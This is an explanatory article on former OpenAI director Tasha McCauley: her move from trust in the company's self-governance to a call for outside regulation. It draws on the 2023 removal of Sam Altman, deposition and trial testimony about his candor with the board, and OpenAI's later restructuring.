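# Tasha McCauley on OpenAI: from trust in self-governance to a call for outside regulation

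## Tasha McCauley and the OpenAI board she joined

Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from 2018 to 2023. She says she joined hoping that an AI company could govern itself, meaning control its own conduct through internal bodies and rules that no outside authority could enforce. She no longer thinks it can. In their Economist article *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) argued that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for external regulation, or rules that governments make and enforce.

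Her co-author, Helen Toner, is a policy researcher who served on the same board. In November 2023, they and two other directors removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within a week, and both women lost their seats. McCauley later gave a longer account in a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) for the lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, brought against Altman and the company. A jury in Oakland, California, watched parts of the video of the deposition on 7 May 2026, as reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), a local news outlet.

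McCauley's career has mostly been in start-ups. The *Team* page of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that works on AI policy, describes her as a former chief executive of GeoSim Systems and a co-founder of Fellow Robots. GeoSim is an Israeli company that models cities, according to *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, a paper by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025). The Mendocino Voice also calls McCauley an AI educator, and she and Toner both sit on GovAI's board of directors. Fan and Nguyen count her among the adherents of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and that takes long-run risks from AI seriously. They suggest that this may have influenced her decisions as a director.

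It is slightly unclear when McCauley joined the board. When Musk left in February 2018, OpenAI (2018) listed the board as Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Holden Karnofsky and Altman, and promised to add another director soon. The Mendocino Voice says McCauley joined in November of that year. Fan and Nguyen reviewed the charity's tax filings and found her first listed in the 2018 filing, which doesn't give a start date.

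### A charity with a company underneath it

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit research venture. Its backers, including Musk and Altman, intended to contribute $1 billion over time and to publish the results for anyone to use. Fan and Nguyen quote Altman on the appeal of non-profit status: "It's not like we have a duty to shareholders." OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Toner and McCauley describe as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, benefits all of humanity.

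By March 2019, OpenAI had decided that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019). As a charity, it had no shares to sell, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could raise money from investors and give employees a stake similar to start-up equity. The charity controlled the subsidiary.

The charity wholly owned a small company that governed the subsidiary, so a majority of the charity's board (hereafter the non-profit board) had the final say over both. Investors were limited partners, who supplied money and had a claim on returns but did not run the business.

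OpenAI then capped its first-round investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in, and it expected to negotiate lower multiples later. An investor who put in $1 million could receive at most $100 million, and anything above that belonged to the charity. The cap would matter only if OpenAI succeeded on an enormous scale. Short of that, an investor had the same reasons to want growth as any other investor.

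OpenAI tried to address those reasons in its legal agreements. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the subsidiary's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, OpenAI's statement of principles, came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake as a result. A later operating agreement, which the campaign Not For Private Gain quotes, also put the duty to the mission ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including decisions about any payout.

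Microsoft became the largest backer, with $1 billion in 2019 and, by Fan and Nguyen's figure, $13.75 billion in all, much of it in the form of cloud computing. It got no seat on the board for this. It also accepted an unusual term: its licences did not cover AGI, and the non-profit board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. In principle, then, a handful of directors could cut off the biggest investor's access to the most valuable thing the company might ever make. (The general design lasted until October 2025, when, as OpenAI's *Our structure* page explains, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit holds a 26% stake.)

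Directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf. In an ordinary company the beneficiaries are the shareholders, but OpenAI's directors had to exercise their duty to further the mission. The company's former page on its structure, which Fan and Nguyen quote, named the charity's principal beneficiary as "humanity, not OpenAI investors". A majority of the directors could add or remove board members, so *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of Altman's removal, described the board as "answerable only to itself".

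### Why it needed a candid chief executive

These rules kept investors from controlling OpenAI but did much less to keep the board informed. The 2019 announcement covers money and votes in some detail but includes nothing about what managers must report to the board, or when.

That gap matters because of how such boards work. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify as an expert, told the same jury that a non-profit's board oversees the officers rather than managing the organisation, and that one of its most important jobs is to choose the chief executive and judge their work. By 2023 the directors who did not work at OpenAI had careers elsewhere. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and Toner worked at a research centre at Georgetown University. They would not normally be present when staff decided to release a product or skip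 a review, so they could object only if someone told them.

So the arrangement depended on candor, which meant telling the board, truthfully and without being asked, what it needed to know to oversee the company. McCauley also said in her deposition that the structure needed OpenAI's leadership to keep the board informed. Altman, who ran the company and sat on the board that supervised him, was best placed to do this.

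### What she says she expected

The evidence for McCauley's early view is two statements she made later. In the Economist article, she and Toner recalled that when OpenAI recruited them, they were "cautiously optimistic" that its approach "could offer a blueprint for responsible AI development". In the deposition, she said she had been "cautiously optimistic" about the non-profit structure and had believed OpenAI to be "oriented around its mission" and "structured to resist pressure from investors".

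She had been off the board for six months when the article appeared, and the deposition followed about a year later. Someone who has fallen out with an institution has some reason to remember giving it a fair chance. The repeated phrase also looks more like a settled way of telling the story than a second, independent memory. Her recollection may still be true, and nothing in the record of her service contradicts it.

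If McCauley joined in November 2018, she joined a charity that lived on donations, which fits awkwardly with her optimism about a structure built to resist investors. The subsidiary that took investors' money, and the rules meant to limit their influence, became public in March 2019. She may have known of the plan when she accepted the seat, or she may be blurring the first few months together in memory. Either way, her optimism is best read as a view of the arrangement she saw take shape early in her term.

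The optimism was also limited. Toner and McCauley describe the structure as unprecedented and say that "it seemed worth trying", as one might say of an experiment. McCauley stayed on the board for five years, through the creation of the subsidiary and the Microsoft deals. She had no publicly visible financial reason to stay, since OpenAI's independent directors held no equity in it. But she might have stayed either because she was pleased with how things were going or because she was worried and wanted to keep watch, so her long service is little evidence of what she thought at any given point.

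### A smaller board

The board changed a good deal while McCauley was on it. Karnofsky left in 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined that May. Toner joined in September, and OpenAI (2021) presented her appointment as a sign of its commitment to safe deployment. The board had nine directors at the end of 2022, but three left between March and July 2023: the investor Reid Hoffman, over possible conflicts with his investments; Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's; and Hurd, who was running for president.

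Nobody had filled the empty seats by November, which left three directors who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three who did not (D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner). OpenAI had described its board as majority independent, but independent directors now made up only half of it.

A majority is five on a board of nine and four on a board of six. With six members, the three outsiders needed just one insider to join them to remove the chief executive, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so.

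### 16 to 22 November 2023

On Thursday 16 November the four of them signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They were unanimous, according to trial evidence reported by Field (2026) in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*.

The board announced its decision on Friday 17 November. In its statement (OpenAI, 2023), it said that after a deliberative review it had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job, and that it no longer had confidence in him. The statement gave no examples, and the directors' specific complaints came out later, in interviews and in court. Altman also lost his board seat. Brockman lost both the chair and his seat, and although the board meant to keep him on as an employee, he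 quit the same day. According to Fan and Nguyen, Microsoft learned of the decision about a minute before everybody else.

By Saturday, sources were telling reporters that the board, under pressure from investors and employees, wanted Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday 19 November the board instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch, and said in a statement that it stood firmly by its decision. During these days the directors also discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic and making Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Toner testified about this at the trial and called it one of a set of difficult options, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

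On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered to hire every OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Nadella told the court in 2026 that he had worried the two men would start a new company, and had wanted them at Microsoft instead.

On the same day, most of OpenAI's staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. They called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and asked for two new lead independent directors, suggesting Hurd and Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 signatures from a staff of 700. Field gives more than 750 within days, which implies a staff somewhat larger than 700. Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed, four days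 after he had put his name to the removal, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. That morning Murati texted Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign".

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new initial board. Its members were Taylor as chair, former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only one of the four signatories to keep a seat. Brockman returned as president, but neither he nor Altman initially had a board seat.

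McCauley's exit is harder to date exactly. Confino (2023), in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks ‘ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class’*, reported that negotiations over whether she, Toner and Sutskever might return were still under way on the afternoon of Wednesday 22 November. A day later Wade and Bach (2023), two business-school professors, wrote that all three were off the board. They described this as a removal, while according to The Mendocino Voice, McCauley resigned after Altman's reinstatement. The two descriptions are not very different, since the staff had made the directors' resignations a condition of staying.

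## Candor: what the directors say they were not told

McCauley said in her deposition that OpenAI's directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice. A board can work with a chief executive it often disagrees with, because it can question plans, ask for more figures and vote no. Those checks stop working once directors doubt the chief executive's honesty, because they rely on the same person for the figures and for any assurance that nothing is missing.

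When Musk's lawyers questioned McCauley in 2025, she gave the examples that were missing from the board's 2023 announcement. The court unsealed parts of the transcript before the trial, and *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quoted the passage on why the board acted.

She described the directors' worries as "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from OpenAI's senior leaders. The last two overlap a good deal, because some of what the directors knew about the alleged lies came from Sutskever and Murati, the leaders whose warnings are on record.

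McCauley also said that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) gives the longer phrase that Musk's lawyer later put to Altman. McCauley was relaying what others had told the board, and she was not around the staff much herself. Sutskever recalled seeing her at OpenAI's offices about as often as the board met.

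The lawyer listed six incidents and asked McCauley whether each had contributed to the board's decision. She agreed every time, mostly with just "yes", so loaded words such as "misrepresentation" and "foot-dragging" were the lawyer's. Her answers show that the incidents influenced her, but not how she learned of them.

### Who should sit on the board

One incident was the failure to appoint an AI safety expert as a director. In 2023 the board was trying to add members, and according to Heath it considered four safety specialists: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner said in her own deposition that Altman dragged his feet, contributed significantly to a deadlock, and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups instead.

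McCauley was more careful, and her wording is easier to defend. Asked about Altman's "foot-dragging", she replied that the failure to add independent members and a safety expert had "exacerbated our concerns". Altman had a vote and was entitled to prefer other candidates, and nobody says he hid his preference. Taken alone, the episode is weak evidence that he resisted oversight and hardly any evidence that he was dishonest.

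Toner had a stronger example involving D'Angelo. The directors had agreed that a conflict of interest became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's. D'Angelo's company, Quora, sold a product called Poe that ran on other firms' models, but trained none of its own. Altman nevertheless emailed the board in April 2023, saying that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down.

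When Toner objected, Brockman gave a different reason. He said that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside the company. Altman then agreed to talk to D'Angelo about it. Toner says she later learned that Altman had never tried to solve that problem and had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had become more active. That is her inference, but the reasons changed partly over email, so documents should be able to confirm or refute it.

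She also testified that Altman wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's campaign while expecting Hurd to return to the board. McCauley, Toner and D'Angelo told him this was inappropriate. Toner took the idea as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". On candor, though, the episode counts slightly in Altman's favour, because he raised the plan with the directors and dropped it when they objected.

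Another of the six incidents concerned Toner's seat on the board. In October 2023 she published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, he called it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He had discussed with Altman whether to ask her to leave, and supported the idea at least at one point. McCauley confirmed that Altman had falsely claimed she had said Toner should obviously go.

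McCauley knows best what she said about Toner, but she presumably learned what Altman claimed she had said from someone he had spoken to. Sutskever's testimony shows that Altman was discussing Toner's removal at the time, which makes the story plausible but doesn't confirm the remark. If Altman did say it, it mattered, because on a board of six, a director who believes that a colleague has already made up her mind may well follow her. Of all the incidents, this is also the one that a misunderstanding could most easily explain, since people do leave conversations with different ideas of what was agreed.

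### What the safety board had approved

Three of the incidents involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body meant to review new models before release. It was separate from the board of directors, which relied on others to tell it what the safety board had decided.

McCauley confirmed that one factor in the removal was Altman's claim that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, the language model released in March 2023. The exchange doesn't cover what was wrong with the claim. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Toner had asked for proof and found that only one of the three had been approved. This should be the easiest of the six to check, because the safety board should have records of what it approved. If they match Hagey's account, Altman told the directors something untrue about a safety check, though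 the records wouldn't show whether he knew it was untrue.

The second incident was a test of GPT-4 in India. Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress who wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices, say that the test took place in 2022, inside a new version of Microsoft's Bing search engine, before the safety board had approved the model. Microsoft first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, so it is fairly well established that the test took place.

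Altman's part in the test is less clear. McCauley agreed that he had failed to disclose it, which assumes he knew about it and knew that the safety review had not happened. Hagey reported that the directors heard about the test from an employee, after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. His silence is consistent with concealment, but also with his not yet having heard what OpenAI's partner had done, or not having grasped that it mattered. Even on the kindest reading, the directors were relying on chance to learn that a safety review had not happened.

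The third, and the best documented, concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of the model. McCauley agreed that Altman had falsely claimed OpenAI's legal department told him the model did not need a safety board review, and added that the directors "saw screenshots to that effect". Murati had heard the claim from Altman directly. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she testified it was false.

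The directors received the screenshots in a 52-page memo by Sutskever. Its section on this episode was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, the executive whose legal opinion was in question, and the DSB is the safety board. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever how he knew. He said that every screenshot in the section came from Murati, that he had believed her, and that he had not spoken to Kwon. He also did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board in the end, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

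Murati's testimony supports the claim that Altman misstated the lawyers' view. Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, went further and contended that Altman had released the model without a review, but Sutskever's answers do not support this. Schizer, the governance expert, told jurors that a board could not tolerate such conduct even if the model proved safe. He was assuming Molo's version of the facts, as expert witnesses do.

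### ChatGPT's release

McCauley confirmed that Altman had not told the board about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it in November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things". She took it as a sign that Altman was not motivated to help the directors oversee him, as Field and Lopatto reported.

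Zilis, who was on the board at the time, gave a similar account. She said that the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about such a large event happening "without any semblance of board communication", and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. She left the board before Altman's removal, so she had no vote to justify, but she has four children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial. Her testimony still helps corroborate this point, because OpenAI's side has not really disputed it.

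OpenAI's side disputed how much this mattered. Taylor and Summers, two of the new directors, wrote in The Economist on 30 May 2024 that ChatGPT had started as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That reasonably explains why managers might not have thought to warn the directors, since few people at OpenAI expected the product to become what it did. But the directors were complaining partly about a habit of not being told things, and even if this release seemed minor, that doesn't explain why the directors of the charity in charge should have learned of it from social media.

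### How many witnesses are there?

The broadcaster DW reported that Molo, while cross-examining Altman, cited seven former OpenAI officials who had said that Altman was not trustworthy. How much weight that number deserves depends on how many of the seven had firsthand knowledge.

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever wrote the memo after discussions with the three independent directors, one or more of whom asked him for supporting screenshots. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, as did the memo's claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard that from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. The memo named several people the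 board might want to talk to, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had talked to them.

He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but when she asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no. He had come to think less of his secondhand evidence without concluding that it was false. He had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and waiting for a board whose majority was not obviously friendly with Altman. He was therefore likely to find a colleague's complaints persuasive.

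Some of Sutskever's evidence was first-hand. He said that Altman had told him and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati described the same habit from her own experience, with Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The two accounts support each other, but they mostly describe how Altman treated executives, and a manager who tells people what they want to hear does not necessarily deceive a board.

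Toner and McCauley are harder to treat as independent sources. Toner testified that there was "no single cause" for the removal but a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight, which is close to McCauley's list. They had attended the same meetings and read the same memo. By 2025 they had also written publicly about the removal together, which probably explains some of the agreement in their wording.

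The witnesses' interests also matter. By the time of the trial, Murati and Sutskever each ran their own AI company. But Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI that had grown in value, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers, which gave him some reason to go easy on it. In November 2023, Murati had wanted Altman back and criticised the board's process, but she still testified that he had lied to her and that the problems continued after his return. She is hard to portray as a partisan of the old board, and her account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode is probably the strongest single piece of evidence against him.

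Zilis's other example is much weaker. She told the court that a proposed deal with Helion, a fusion energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested, had made her uneasy. She may have been right that the deal was a strange bet, but the two men had disclosed their interests and did not vote on it (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

### The WilmerHale review

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's removal, and Taylor and Summers led the committee in charge. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted because its relationship with Altman had broken down and it had lost trust in him, not out of concern about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale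 concluded that the directors had been within their discretion to dismiss him, but that his conduct did not make dismissal necessary.

Toner and McCauley responded with a joint statement on the day of the announcement. They said they hoped the new board would hold OpenAI to its mission, and that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". They did not list the incidents, so readers at the time had only the two sides' conflicting claims.

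Taylor and Summers relied heavily on the review when they answered the two women's Economist article that May. They did not accept the former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman, and that they had found him "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact.

Neither point refutes McCauley's main complaint, that the directors could not trust what Altman told them, including what he told them about safety reviews. A finding that they acted because they had lost trust in him, and not because a product alarmed them, fits that complaint fairly well. OpenAI's summary did not go through the incidents, so it leaves open the more important question of whether they had good grounds for losing trust. When Taylor and Summers called Altman "highly forthcoming", they could speak only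 for the months after his return. He had good reason to keep the new board informed, since the last one had dismissed him for lack of candor. Their experience is decent evidence that he can do so, but not good evidence of what he did in 2022.

WilmerHale's full reasoning might have settled some of this, but The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the firm had produced no written report. Outsiders have only the summary published by OpenAI, the company under review. They can't tell, for example, whether the investigators looked up the GPT-4 approvals, or what Kwon told them if they asked. Zilis said at the trial that the lack of a public account worried her more than anything else about the episode.

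McCauley also doubted that Taylor could be impartial. Altman had favoured him as a director before the crisis. She recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor then, and that Taylor might have mentioned having known Altman for a long time and having many connections to him. She hedged this heavily, and she was recalling someone else's conversation. If her recollection is right, Taylor was open about these ties. Sutskever knew of no reason to question Taylor's or Summers's independence, and D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman, still sat on the new board.

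### Altman's answer and the verdict

On 12 May 2026, Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the Board," according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He said he felt bad about "misunderstandings", and he agreed that there had been a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". He also said that when the directors dismissed him, they told him only that he was not consistently candid and refused to explain further.

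Under cross-examination, Altman was polite and revealed little. When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, but he could not say whether they would agree. When Molo raised McCauley's phrase about a toxic culture of lying, Altman said he was not aware of it "in those words".

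These denials concern his intent and character. Reporters in the courtroom did not record him giving his version of each of the six incidents, and Molo gave him little chance to, since many of his questions were about who had called him a liar.

Altman was more specific about OpenAI's start-up fund, a matter outside the six. Toner had testified that the board learned he owned the fund only after D'Angelo heard questions about it at a dinner and emailed to ask how it worked. This mattered because Altman was supposed to be a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. He told the court that he had never received money from the fund, and that he had been its general partner temporarily, for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity. If so, he had no improper gain to hide, but the tax explanation doesn't address the directors' complaint that he had not told them.

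The trial did not resolve any of this. Musk sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the question of whether Altman had been honest with his directors in 2022 and 2023 was background to those claims. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued after the time limit of two to three years. They could reach that finding without deciding whether McCauley or Altman was telling the truth. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal.

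## Self-governance: does it fail under profit pressure?

If all six incidents happened as McCauley agreed they did, they would show that one chief executive misled one board, which a board can usually deal with by replacing the chief executive. The incidents alone can't support her conclusion in The Economist, which was about AI companies in general.

Her change of mind was also narrower than the article's headline suggests. She had joined OpenAI thinking that self-governance might be enough, and by May 2024 she thought that nobody should rely on it. Toner and McCauley wrote that it "cannot reliably withstand" profit incentives. The word "reliably" matters because a company might govern itself well for years and still be a poor safeguard for the public. They did not write that boards, safety teams or internal reviews were useless, and McCauley's testimony implies that she valued such checks,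 since she objected to Altman getting in their way. The local news site Piedmont Exedra reported that she also described growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

The article's argument needs four premises:

1. If any AI company could have governed itself, it was OpenAI.
2. OpenAI failed to do so.
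3. Profit incentives caused the failure.
4. The same pressure will defeat other companies' arrangements.

Toner and McCauley state most of this outright. They leave the step from OpenAI to other companies largely to the reader.

### Was OpenAI the best candidate?

OpenAI's directors were legally about as safe from investors as directors can be. Anthropic, by comparison, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. Gadinis (2026), in slides for a law class, notes that the trustees may elect a majority of Anthropic's board. But a supermajority of investors can remove the trustees, a provision that Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, call a "kill switch". OpenAI's investors had no comparable power over its directors.

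The practical side of OpenAI's design was weaker. Insiders held half the seats by November 2023, and the board depended on managers for its information. OpenAI could have written rules against both in 2019 without changing the legal structure. So the premise is fair about OpenAI's legal powers, and probably about its intentions, but the company had not built the best version of its own idea. It is also unclear whether Anthropic has built a better one, because, as Gadinis points out, its trust has not yet faced real stress.

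### What failed

The directors had the power to dismiss Altman, and they used it. They could not keep him dismissed.

The staff would have disputed that this was a failure. In their letter, which Fan and Nguyen quote, they accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company". On that view, OpenAI was still governing itself when it corrected a bad decision. But the design gave the final judgement about the mission to the non-profit board, not to employees or Microsoft. If they could overturn the board's most important decision within a week, the design did not work as OpenAI had described it.

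Toner and McCauley also wrote that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance", as quoted in Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024). Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, put the departures at almost half of OpenAI's safety researchers. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a team preparing for AGI, told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI had become more focused on products while she worked there, and that the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She left after learning in late 2024 that OpenAI was going to dissolve her team.

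All of this is decent evidence about OpenAI's direction after the old board lost. It doesn't explain why the board lost.

### Where the money comes in

Most of McCauley's evidence concerns Altman's honesty, and people mislead their boards for many reasons besides profit, such as impatience, dislike of supervision, or a wish to please whoever is in the room. Altman held no equity in OpenAI, though *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review that campaigners published in 2026, puts his personal stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. Taylor, summing up the WilmerHale review, called the affair "simply a breakdown in trust", according to OODA Loop (2024).

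Some of the incidents have a plausible commercial motive. For instance, skipping a safety review gets a model to customers sooner. But nobody has produced evidence that Altman had a commercial motive for misstating the lawyers' advice, if he did misstate it.

Money explains much more about the five days after the dismissal. The charity controlled a company whose value lay mainly in its researchers and in computing power supplied by Microsoft, but the directors could not force the researchers to stay or Microsoft to keep supplying it. Many employees held equity, and OpenAI was preparing a tender offer in which they could sell shares to investors, at a valuation that press reports put at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt, which gave staff a large and immediate financial reason to want the dismissal reversed.

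Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff made it easy for them to leave. Microsoft already had licences to OpenAI's existing technology, so a team that moved there probably wouldn't have had to start from scratch. If most of the staff had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of a company that could no longer do much.

Microsoft also had a lot at stake. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the company had recognised $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by September 2025, as Field and Lopatto reported.

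The leverage of OpenAI's staff and Microsoft supports McCauley's conclusion better than anything about Altman's character, because even an unusually honest chief executive would have had both groups behind him. OpenAI had paid for talent with equity and for computing with a claim on returns, which gave both groups the power to reverse a board decision without having a vote on the board.

It is harder to say how much of the revolt was about money. In the passages that Fan and Nguyen quote, the staff wrote about competence and the mission, not about shares, though few people would mention a share sale in an open letter. Murati wanted Altman back despite her own complaints about him. Loyalty, fear for OpenAI's survival and the tender offer all gave staff reasons to want him back, and nobody has managed to separate their effects.

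### The directors' own part in it

The main rival explanation is that the directors had a workable system and used it badly. When OpenAI's side questioned Toner about the decision, it emerged that Altman and Brockman had been given no chance to respond and that the directors had not pulled either man's personnel files. Field and Lopatto reported that the directors also had not consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers.

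WilmerHale had made similar criticisms two years earlier. According to OpenAI's published summary, the firm found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without a full inquiry or warning to key stakeholders. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company, as Good Morning America reported. That was a serious misjudgement, because the directors knew who supplied the computing power and who held the equity, and they announced the decision without giving staff any example of what Altman had done.

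In their defence, the directors did look for evidence first, in the form of Sutskever's screenshots. They also had some reason for secrecy, since an open inquiry would have relied on witnesses who reported to Altman, when he was already discussing Toner's removal. McCauley testified that after the dismissal the directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Advance notice would have given the two men longer to make those calls. Taylor, who had no obvious reason to flatter his predecessors, said the review had concluded that the directors acted in good faith.

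Still, the board could have put Altman on leave, hired an outside law firm and told the staff roughly what the firm was investigating. If employees had seen a documented case, they might have split instead of nearly all signing the letter. Or the delay might have given Microsoft more time to prepare its offer.

The criticism weakens the claim that profit caused the failure more than the claim that self-governance is unreliable. If one badly handled week was enough to bring down the board, the arrangement had very little margin for error, which is close to McCauley's point. A government regulator can handle a case just as badly, but it usually keeps operating afterwards.

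### From one company to the rest

There are too few cases like OpenAI to estimate how often self-governance fails. Fortune (2026) counts three for-profit businesses that have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's ended in "spectacular failure", OpenAI had its crisis in 2023, and Anthropic filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public.

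The argument therefore has to rest on how the pressure works, and that reasoning applies fairly well to other companies. Every company at the front of AI development needs a lot of capital and has to recruit from a small pool of sought-after researchers, who usually want equity. A board that annoys investors and researchers at the same time will be in trouble at any of these companies.

In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Fried and Reiter nonetheless say they think Anthropic is much less likely to suffer a breakdown of this sort. Nearly the reverse of McCauley's, their worry is about what self-appointed guardians can do to a company's investors, and they suggest that this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted its kill switch. For someone with McCauley's concerns, the kill switch looks more like a concession made in advance, because a large enough majority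 of investors can remove the trustees. It may well prevent a crisis like OpenAI's, but it would do so by settling the matter in the investors' favour.

Caputo instead concludes from OpenAI's failure that companies should insulate their internal overseers much better. His model is the independent government agency. Governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can't dismiss them without cause, and the Fed doesn't depend on Congress for its budget. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to pass warnings about dangerous models up to the leadership and the board, had none of these protections in 2024. The chief executive appointed its members, who rotated every year. Caputo would have the board ratify appointments, protect members from dismissal and set aside safety funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth.

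This would have helped with the problem McCauley described most fully, because directors could have learned from a protected safety team, rather than from Altman, which models had passed a review. It would have done much less about the staff letter, because protecting a safety team doesn't stop several hundred other employees from threatening to resign. Caputo concedes that stronger institutions inside a company might not be enough, and writes that "some kind of external regulation would still be necessary".

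### The recapitalization

OpenAI's structure survived the crisis, but less than a year later the company tried to replace it. The first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the non-profit in control of a new public benefit corporation. Both officials allowed that plan to proceed in October 2025.

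OpenAI's own explanation of why it needed the change is probably the clearest evidence that profit pressure matters. The newsletter Obsolete reported that the company had told the California attorney general in writing that "many potential investors in OpenAI’s recent funding rounds declined to invest" because of its non-profit governance. Investors objected to the safeguard itself, not to anyone's lack of candor, and the company set about removing it.

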